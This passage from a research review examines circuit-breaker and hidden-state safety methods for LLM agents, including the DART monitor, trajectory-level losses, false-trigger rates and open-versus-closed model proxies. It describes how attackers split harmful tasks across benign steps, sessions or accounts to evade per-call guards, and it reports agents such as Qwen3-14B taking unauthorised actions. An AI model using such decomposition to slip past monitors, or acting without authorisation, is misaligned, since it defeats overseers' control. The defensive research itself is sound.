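How much a representation loss could have helped against such a campaign depends on what each interaction contained. If one of them included the overall aim, the model's hidden states could have reflected it. If the attackers supplied only routine technical subtasks, no hidden state would have contained the plan, and the developer would have had to connect the sessions by other means. One proposal is to store each user's recent requests and check them together. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade this by using several accounts,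 or different models for different parts of the task.

### Adding up small changes in the hidden state

For harm within one conversation, a 2026 monitor called DART provides evidence that the signal does build up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured how far an agent's hidden state moves each time a user message or tool result arrives. They took the average movement in harmful runs, subtracted the average movement in benign ones, and used the result as a safety direction, u. Each new segment then gets a score, and the monitor adds the scores:

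segment score = (state after − state before) · u

running total = (latest state − starting state) · u

The intermediate states cancel out, so the running total depends only on the first and latest states. The latest hidden state therefore carries the evidence from the whole conversation, and a training loss could in principle act on that state without a separate memory.

But ordinary activity also moves the state, and that movement adds up too. Suppose each ordinary segment scores −2 and each harmful one scores 3. A run with five ordinary segments and two harmful ones ends at −4, so it looks safer than it did at the start. If the developer adjusts u so that ordinary segments average 0 and harmful ones still score 3, the same run ends at 6.

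DART makes this adjustment by removing from u the direction in which benign runs move on average and the main directions in which they vary. These directions reflected, among other things, the position in the run, the difference between user messages and tool results, and which tool the agent had called. On ASEval, a benchmark in which about a quarter of the segments are harmful, the adjustment raised the share of harmful runs caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model. A rerouting loss could have the same problem. If the harmful runs in its training data were longer than the benign ones, or used different tools, the model might learn to break down late in any long run.

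When the total crosses a threshold, DART adds a reminder that identifies the segment with the highest score and tells the agent not to continue with the harmful task. The table gives averages over six models:

| Result | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 100% | 60–85% across models |
| Benign runs flagged | 12% | 0% |
| Attack success, before and after DART | 84% → 25% | 97% → 52% |
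| Benign runs without a refusal, before and after | 93% → 85% | 97% → 97% |

A system that checked each tool call against written rules flagged none of the split attacks, because each call obeyed its rule. DART also worked on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it caught 85% of harmful runs on ASEval and all of them on MT-AgentRisk. It also flagged 17% of the benign runs on MT-AgentRisk. So routing between experts doesn't seem to prevent this signal from building up.

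MT-AgentRisk may be too easy a test of detection. Even the unadjusted direction separated its harmful and benign runs almost perfectly, and the higher refusal rates on its split tasks suggest that their parts are less benign than those in DeCompBench. The attack success figures count any final reply that isn't a refusal as a success, without checking whether the agent did damage. They still show that detecting harm doesn't always stop it. DART detected every harmful run on MT-AgentRisk, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B went on without refusing in about half of them.

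### Feedback that takes effect in the last layers

*Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a second study of tool agents, looked at where in the network such reminders take effect. It resumed eight open-weight agents from identical points after an adversarial conversation, with either a neutral reminder to review the remaining task or one that also told them to consider safety and permissions. On tasks that offered an unauthorised action, Qwen3-14B took that action after both reminders in 85.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. The safety reminder also made some agents fail harmless tasks that they had completed after the neutral one, in up to 13.1% of cases.

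The researchers then copied the hidden state of the last token from the run with the safety reminder into the run with the neutral one, one layer at a time. They measured the effect as

effect = 1 − cos(original next-token scores, scores after the copy)

The effect was negligible through the early and middle layers and peaked between 95.8% and 98.4% of the way through the network in all eight agents. Its peak size varied more than thirtyfold across the agents.

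The original circuit breakers applied their loss roughly one-third and two-thirds of the way through the network. If an agent decided only in its last layers whether to obey a safety reminder, a loss at those earlier layers might act on states that didn't yet contain the decision.

The measurement doesn't establish this, though. The researchers concede that a change close to the output has a larger effect on the output because fewer layers remain to alter or dilute it. They also replaced the state of only one token, so after a copy at a middle layer, the later layers could still get information about the neutral reminder from the states of all the other tokens. Rerouting changes the model's weights and can affect every token, so it should have much more influence at a middle layer than a single copied state does.

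The study's controls give the finding some support. In most agents, but not all, copying the state at the late layer made the next tool call match the safety run more often than copying it at half depth or adding random noise did. The study trained no loss at any layer, so it is reasonable to conclude only that developers should test late layers as well as middle ones when they adapt circuit breakers to agents. The drawback of a late loss is that it leaves fewer layers for a rerouted state to disrupt and is closer to ordinary training on the output.

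### Training on whole trajectories

One remedy is to train on complete runs, and some evidence for this comes from training with ordinary losses on output text. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but can go wrong if the agent is careless. In one example, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B looked up the patient's records, guessed a dose and entered it. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

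Plaut collected 3,888 trajectories from 27 models and had two of those models score each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. He then trained four dense models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs for the same task more likely relative to the worse one. Each output was a full trajectory, so nobody had to decide which step caused the problem.

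He expected later training on helpfulness to undo the safety training. To measure how much of the gain survived, he computed

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

For example, safety scores of 2.3, 1.5 and 2.5, in the order they appear in the formula, would give a persistence of 0.8/1.0, or 80%. Persistence averaged 84% across the four models. When the training order was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived the later safety training.

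This is encouraging, but Plaut hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, which would explain why it didn't undo the safety gains. The models also became less helpful as they became safer, and a linear fit between the two changes had an R² of 0.77. Training on both goals at once didn't remove the trade-off, even though some of the example trajectories were both safe and helpful.

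The results don't show that circuit breakers would last as well. Plaut trained on output text. His second stage also rewarded helpfulness, whereas the further training that undid other representation-level defences used harmful material. ToolEmu mainly tests whether agents are careless, not whether they resist someone who splits a harmful task on purpose.

ReDiR, a defence against harmful tasks split into steps, comes closer to representation-level training. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) freeze the agent's weights and train a separate encoder. Before each action, the encoder compresses the conversation into a short set of hidden vectors and feeds them into the model to steer what it does next. They report attack success below 8% with three models, compared with about 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defence. Attack success stayed below 7% on eight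 kinds of tool absent from the training data.

ReDiR is good evidence that training can make a model act on harm spread over a conversation. It's weaker evidence for circuit breakers, because the protection is in an added component that anyone running an open-weight model could leave out.

### A loss for trajectories and the problem of labels

Nobody seems to have trained a rerouting loss on whole agent trajectories. One version would let m be the first step at which the conversation so far shows that continuing would complete the harm:

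trajectory loss = average of ReLU(cos(hₜ, hₜ⁰)) over harmful-run steps from m onward + λ × average of ‖hₜ − hₜ⁰‖ over all retained steps

Here hₜ is the trained model's hidden state when it chooses action t, hₜ⁰ is the original model's hidden state at the same point, and λ sets the weight on the retain loss. The retained steps would include those before m in harmful runs and every step in benign runs. In the kitchen example, m might be the third spoonful. The retain set would also contain third spoonfuls for a much larger pot, so the model couldn't learn to break down at the third request regardless of the pot's size.

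Finding m is difficult. The simpler option of labelling every step of a harmful run as harmful would put the first spoonful in both sets. The text up to that point is the same in both runs, so the model's state is also the same, and training cannot satisfy both losses. For example, if the original state is (3, 4), moving it to (4, −3) reduces the rerouting loss from 1 to 0 but raises the retain loss from 0 to about 7.1. Setting m too late avoids this conflict but trains the model to stop after the damage is done.

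People who label individual steps face many borderline cases. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) labeled 731 steps from runs on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and marked 206 safe, 210 unsafe and 315 controversial. Counting the controversial steps as harmful would give a developer two and a half times as many harmful examples as counting only the unsafe ones. Steps are probably even harder to label when someone has deliberately split up a task.

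Dai and colleagues have a partial solution. They record what the model does when given a plain statement of the harmful task, then train the encoder to produce the same safe behavior from the split conversation, where the task is never stated outright. They take training examples only from the final turn and discard any conversation in which earlier actions have already done the harm, so they don't have to search the whole run for m.

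A rerouting loss could use this approach, perhaps by taking its target from the model's hidden states when the task is explicit. But the approach works only for tasks the developer can state in advance. Circuit breakers already require the trainer to list harmful outputs, and a trajectory-level version would also require the trainer to anticipate how harmless actions could combine to cause harm. Training would also take more compute. Plaut's runs took about 20 GPU-hours per configuration, compared with about 20 minutes for the original circuit breakers.

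### False triggers in long runs

A safeguard that acts at every step gets more chances to interrupt legitimate work as runs grow longer. If it has a probability p of triggering wrongly at each of n independent steps, the chance that it stops a benign run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the safeguard has a probability p of 0.1% of stopping each benign step, a benign run of 500 steps has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, chance of finishing, so the safeguard stops 39% of such runs.

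| False triggers per step | Benign runs stopped, 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

Most existing guards have false-alarm rates well above 0.1%. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) measured false alarms on individual steps for a range of guard models that read text. The rates ran from about 1% to 63% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack an agent's task. On AgentHarm they ran from 8% to 88%, though the safe steps may come from runs with a harmful request, which would make them easy to mistake for unsafe ones. On AgentDojo, writing the same tool call as a shell command raised the false-alarm rate of four of the five specialised guards by 21 to 47 percentage points.

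Circuit breakers act on hidden states, so they could disrupt harmless steps more or less often than safeguards that don't. Nobody seems to have measured this per agent step, but chat models trained with circuit breakers failed to answer a few per cent of ordinary requests. That rate would be far too high if it applied to each step of a long run.

The arithmetic probably overestimates how many runs are affected, because real steps aren't independent. At a false-trigger rate of 0.1% per step, a 500-step run has an average of 0.5 false triggers. If the triggers cluster, so that each affected run has ten of them, only 5% of runs are affected. The false triggers would then fall heavily on certain users, such as security researchers, whose runs might almost never finish.

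A stricter setting doesn't solve the problem of harm spread over many steps. If the harmful steps look like benign ones, the safeguard triggers on both at the same rate, so by the same calculation it stops 39% of 500-step runs, whether harmful or benign. Lowering the trigger rate to 0.01% reduces both figures to 5%. Telling harmful runs from benign ones requires information about the run as a whole.

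DART sets its threshold on the highest total in a whole run, aiming to flag 10% of benign runs, so its error rate doesn't multiply with each step in this way. But the 10% target applies only to runs like those used to set the threshold, and the ASEval runs averaged only 6.7 segments. Over 500 steps, even a small leftover drift could push benign runs past the threshold.

A false trigger can do more harm in an agent than in a chat. A chat user who gets a garbled reply can try again, but an agent that breaks down halfway through moving a company's files may leave them split between two places. Mou and colleagues used a guard that warned the agent before an unsafe tool call and let it choose another action, rather than ending the run. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and agents under prompt injection completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks. Rerouting gives the agent no similar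 chance to recover, because it works by making the model's own output incoherent.

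## What open-weight models show about frontier models

Researchers who retrain a model to test these methods nearly always use an open-weight model as a proxy for closed models, which they can't retrain. How much they can learn about closed models this way depends on which open-weight models they have trained and whether closed models would respond to the training in the same way.

### Which models researchers have trained

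The table lists the main experiments that changed a model's weights. "Worked" means training greatly reduced harm or hazardous knowledge without a large loss of ability. "Costly" means the model lost the hazardous knowledge but also much of its general knowledge. In the reasoning column, "RL" marks models that developed their reasoning through reinforcement learning rather than by imitating another model's traces.

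| Model | Parameters, total / active | Design | Reasoning | Tools in test | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7B / 7B | Dense | None | None | Rerouting | Worked |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B / 8B | Dense | None | Single calls | Rerouting | Worked |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7B / 7B | Dense | None | None | Rerouting | Weak |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B / 70B | Dense | None | None | HARC | Worked |
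| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72B / 72B | Dense | None | None | HARC | Worked |
| R1-8B (Llama) | 8B / 8B | Dense | Distilled | None | Rerouting | Worked |
| R1-7B (Qwen) | 7B / 7B | Dense | Distilled | None | Rerouting | Failed |
| OpenThinker-7B (Qwen) | 7B / 7B | Dense | Distilled | None | Rerouting | Failed |
| R1-14B (Qwen) | 14B / 14B | Dense | Distilled | None | Rerouting | Failed |
| R1-14B (Qwen) | 14B / 14B | Dense | Distilled | None | R2MU | Mixed |
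| R1-32B (Qwen) | 32B / 32B | Dense | Distilled | None | SafeReAct | Worked |
| QwQ-32B | 32B / 32B | Dense | RL | None | SafeReAct | Worked |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3B / 2.7B | MoE | None | None | RMU | Costly |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B / 2.4B | MoE | None | None | RMU | Costly |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B / 3B | MoE | Optional | None | RMU | Costly |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B / 3B | MoE | Optional | None | RMU with GRIP | Worked |
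| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B / 13B | MoE | None | None | RASA | Worked |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B / 3.6B | MoE | RL | None | SafeMoE | Worked |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141B / 39B | MoE | None | None | SafeMoE | Worked |

The last three rows use losses on output text or routing, and the others include a loss on hidden states. The leading open systems combine expert routing, reasoning trained with reinforcement learning, and tool use, but no row applies a hidden-state loss to a model with all three. Rerouting appears only on dense models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it failed on the largest of them.

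The rows are also hard to compare because researchers tended to change the method when they changed the kind of model. They applied HARC to the 70-billion-parameter models, SafeReAct to the 32-billion-parameter ones, and misdirection or a routing loss to the MoE models. These results therefore don't show that rerouting would have worked on the large dense model where HARC succeeded, or that it would have caused the side effects that misdirection had on MoE models.

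Limited computing power explains some of the gaps. Li and colleagues stopped at 32 billion parameters because they couldn't fit a larger model on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Liang and colleagues didn't have the computing power to try RASA on DeepSeek-V2 or V3. Researchers have also studied much larger models, but without changing their weights. Dong and colleagues, for example, trained probes to read hidden states in the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3.

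Two arXiv searches found no tests of rerouting on gpt-oss or large MoE models. Such a test could still exist under another name, or a company could have run one without publishing it.

### What developers have disclosed

At least one company has sold access to a model with circuit breakers. Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* presents Cygnet, a paid model built on Llama-3-8B and offered through an interface with tool calling. Zou and colleagues, several of whom worked at Gray Swan, say Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling hidden states. Its average attack success rate was 0.8%, compared with 3.8% for rerouting alone, and its MT-Bench score of 8.21 was slightly above the original model's 8.05. Zou and colleagues don't separate the effect of the circuit breakers from that of the other methods.

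Gray Swan also announced plans to extend the approach to other models, large and small. Its home page now promotes a product that tests agents for misbehavior and another, Cygnal, that classifies and blocks unsafe inputs and outputs while a system runs. The page doesn't mention Cygnet. This fits the wider move towards monitoring, but it isn't evidence that circuit breakers failed on larger models, because a company can change its products for commercial reasons.

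Among developers of frontier models, xAI came closest to announcing that it would use the method. Its draft risk management framework of February 2025 listed circuit breakers among the safeguards xAI "may potentially utilize" and cited the 2024 paper (xAI, 2025). The draft concerned future models that weren't yet in development. Both the August 2025 version (xAI, 2025) and the framework that took effect in June 2026 (xAI, 2026) listed safety training, system prompts and filters, but not circuit breakers.

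xAI may have dropped the idea, or it may never have tried it. It could also use a representation-level loss as part of what it calls safety training, which the frameworks define only as teaching models to recognize and decline harmful requests. The published accounts of safeguards at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed earlier describe monitors that read hidden states. They show that large developers can work with hidden states in production, but not whether any of them trains on those states.

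### The case for using open models

With open weights, outsiders can check a result and find out why it occurred. An extended version of *TraceRouter* tested circuit breakers against five attacks. They raised the average share of attacks that failed from 63.2% to 97.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 6.6% to 90.6% on Mistral-7B. This adds to the evidence that the 2024 results hold when other researchers test them. *AnchorRep* reported an unexplained difference between the released Llama-3 model and a retrained one, which would have been much harder to find if Zou and colleagues had published only their scores.

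Some experiments require access to a model's weights. Liang and colleagues made a trained MoE model use its old routes, which showed that much of its apparent safety depended on routing. Someone who can only send requests to a closed model and read its replies can't run this experiment.

Open models also matter in their own right, because many people run them. A test on Kimi-K3 would be direct evidence about a model people can download, whether or not the results applied to closed ones.

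Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the leading open models trail closed ones by about four months. If so, outsiders can study open models with skills that closed models gained only recently.

That estimate is for the best open models, but the models in the table are older and weaker. Meta released Llama-3-8B in April 2024. The newest model in the table is gpt-oss-20b, whose model card is dated August 2025 (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*). The two trained models that Zou and colleagues released may have narrowed the range of models tested, since new papers can reuse them. The extended version of *TraceRouter* tested its method on a much wider range of systems, including image generators, but its comparison with circuit breakers on language models used the same two models as in 2024.

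### Why the results may not carry over

Models with similar ability can respond differently to the same training. R1-7B and R1-8B learned from the same larger model and are close in size and mathematical skill, yet rerouting worked on R1-8B and failed on R1-7B. A four-month gap in ability is therefore very weak evidence that an open and a closed model have similar internal states.

The distilled models also differ from DeepSeek-R1 itself. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model trained to reason partly through reinforcement learning, while R1-8B is a dense Llama model trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces. That imitation might reproduce the style of R1's reasoning without its internal organization.

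The two 32-billion-parameter models are the closest to a matched comparison. Both are dense models from the Qwen family, but R1-32B learned from another model's reasoning traces, while QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. In a small test, SafeReAct worked about equally well on both, which slightly supports using distilled models as proxies. But SafeReAct applies its loss to the prompt, and the results of applying a loss to the reasoning trace could depend more on how the model learned to reason.

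Scale is a bigger concern for MoE models. Kimi-K3 has about 90 times as many total parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B. If a larger model has more experts, tokens can be routed around the ones that training is meant to change in more ways. But those experts might also specialize more narrowly, which would make the relevant ones easier to find. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, so results at 30 billion parameters can't simply be extrapolated to larger models.

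Closed models have also had different safety training, which affects what further training suits them. Zou and colleagues had to adjust their harmful set for Llama-3 because it already refused reliably. Li and colleagues designed SafeReAct for models with weak safety training or none, whereas Liang and colleagues warn that RASA may not work on a model that doesn't already refuse plain harmful requests. A recipe tuned on one kind of starting model could therefore be wrong for another, and developers of closed models don't publish enough about their safety training for outsiders to match it.

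For these reasons, tests on open models are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. The routing shortcut appeared in three quite different MoE designs, so any developer of an MoE model has reason to check for it. If rerouting works on Llama-3-8B, a developer has reason to try it on a frontier model, but little basis for predicting the attack success rate or how many harmless requests the model would refuse.

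### What training a frontier model would involve

Representation-level training compares the trained model with the original, but adapters avoid the need to store two full copies. The trainer can switch the adapters off to get the original model's hidden states, then switch them on again to train. Without adapters, a second copy of a model with a trillion two-byte parameters would fill another 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 of the graphics processors that Li and colleagues used.

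The original model still has to process every example to produce the reference hidden states. With adapters, a training step consists mainly of a forward pass, which computes the hidden states, and a backward pass, which computes changes to the adapters. The two passes take roughly the same amount of computation, so a second forward pass for the reference states adds about 50%. A trainer could instead compute the reference states once and store them.

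Storage becomes a problem with long contexts. Llama-3-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer, so the reference states for a 300-token reply at two layers take up about 5 megabytes at two bytes per number. For a larger model with 8,192 numbers per token and a loss covering 12 layers, the reference states for one 100,000-token agent run would take up about 20 gigabytes. Applying the loss to fewer tokens would save storage, but the model would still have to process the whole run to give those tokens the right context. Training also needs memory to store activations for the backward pass, or extra computation to recompute them.

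Adapters are less economical in an MoE model because each expert is small. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 768 numbers. A correction of rank 16, the size that Li and colleagues used, adds

16 × (2,048 + 768) = 45,056 numbers per matrix

The adapter has nearly 3% as many parameters as the matrix it modifies, compared with less than 1% for the square matrix described earlier. Across all 6,144 experts, the adapters would have about 830 million parameters.

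Training only some of the experts would reduce this. Liang and colleagues got the best balance of safety and usefulness by selecting 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer. Their activation gap took about 2.4 seconds per example to compute on OLMoE, compared with about 90 seconds for a more elaborate measure of each expert's influence. The two methods chose overlapping sets of experts and led to almost the same harmlessness rates, so the faster one may be good enough. But the activation gap was designed for training on refusals and might not find the best experts for rerouting.

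The developer would also have to tune the training settings. Li and colleagues tried four overall strengths for SafeReAct's loss, from 2 to 20. Harmful replies stayed at or below 1% on both models they tested, but R1-7B's accuracy on GSM8K varied between 86% and 91%. They recommend choosing the strength separately for each new model. On a frontier model, each candidate strength would need to be tested on coding, research and long agent tasks as well as school mathematics, and those tests could take more effort than the training.

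The order of training is another difficulty. If the safety step comes first, later reinforcement learning may undo it. No experiment in the table continued large-scale reinforcement learning after a representation-level step, but OpenThinker-7B, which started from a chat model with safety training, gave harmful replies to 43% of JailbreakBench requests after training on reasoning traces. That training used imitation, and reinforcement learning might do more or less damage. Rewarding task completion would tend to weaken any circuit breaker that interrupted legitimate work, and could also weaken its response to harmful work. If the safety step comes last, the retain set has to preserve everything the model learned from reinforcement learning, and the developer has to repeat the step after every further round.

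Large developers probably have enough compute to apply representation-level training to frontier models. SafeReAct trained for 300 steps of 16 examples each, or 4,800 examples in total. Even if every example were 100,000 tokens long, that would be 480 million tokens, while developers pre-train frontier models on trillions. Representation-level training also takes less compute than some alternatives. SafeChain, for example, took more than ten times as much training as circuit breakers or SafeReAct. Limited compute is a much better explanation for why university researchers have kept to small models than for the lack of public results from companies.

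### Changing one factor at a time

A sequence of experiments could make the existing results easier to interpret. Each step would change one feature of the model or task and, where possible, keep the loss, test requests and judge the same.

| What changes | Possible comparison | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Several training runs on Llama-3-8B | How much results vary by chance |
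| Model family | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B | Whether better data or settings fix rerouting on Qwen |
| Size | Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B | Whether rerouting weakens in larger dense models |
| Reasoning | A Qwen3 model with thinking off, then on | Whether protection extends to the trace |
| Source of reasoning | R1-32B and QwQ-32B | Whether distilled models are good proxies for RL-trained ones |
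| Expert routing | Qwen3-30B-A3B and dense Qwen3 models | Whether routing weakens protection or increases damage |
| Tools | The same model with text, single calls, then full runs | Where protection stops carrying over |
| MoE size | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Whether results hold in a larger MoE model |
| Later training | The same model before and after more RL | Whether the protection lasts |
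| Access | An open model and a closed one | Whether open models predict closed ones |

Qwen offers many of the most useful comparisons, including models that can reason or answer directly with the same weights. But rerouting has already done poorly on a dense Qwen chat model. Until someone finds out why, a failure on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B wouldn't show that expert routing was the cause.

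A dense model can match an MoE model in total parameters or in active parameters, but not both. Researchers could therefore compare Qwen3-30B-A3B with two dense models, Qwen3-32B, which has a similar total, and Qwen3-4B, which has a similar active count. If representation rerouting worked on both dense models and failed on the MoE model, expert routing would be the likely cause. Researchers could then constrain the router and see whether the protection improved, or send harmful text back along its original routes and see whether the protection disappeared.

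Models should be tested at several stages between single calls and full runs, because success on short exchanges can be misleading. RASA made nearly all single-turn replies harmless in the models trained with it. On a fixed set of multi-turn conversations, the harmless share was 68% for OLMoE and 76% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Against an adversary who adapted to the model's replies, an extension of RASA for conversations raised the share from 20% to between 45% and 55%. Liang and colleagues don't know whether the remaining failures come from routing or from experts that training didn't fully correct.

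Each step would also need more test requests than many existing studies use. If a model gives no harmful replies to 100 independent requests, its true rate of harmful replies could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 1,000 requests, the upper limit would be about 0.3%. At every step, the researchers should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests and how much ability it loses.

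Changing one factor at a time can miss problems that appear only when factors combine. For example, a long trace might gradually change an MoE model's routing, even if neither long traces nor routing caused problems separately. The sequence should therefore include some tests of complete systems. The gpt-oss models would suit these tests because OpenAI trained them for both reasoning and tool use, and many research groups can run the smaller one.

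These experiments could also measure how useful proxies are. Before each step, researchers could write down their predictions from the earlier results. If the results on gpt-oss-20b predicted those on gpt-oss-120b, and the results on both predicted those on a trillion-parameter open model, researchers would have some basis for extending the predictions to closed models. If the predictions often failed, another success on an 8-billion-parameter model would add little evidence about closed models.

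Only a developer can take the final step of applying the recipe to a closed model and comparing the result with the prediction. It wouldn't have to publish the weights or the harmful training data. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, for example, the company can give vetted outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of information it publishes only in part. Testers with that kind of access could check the developer's figures for harmful replies, mistaken refusals and lost ability.
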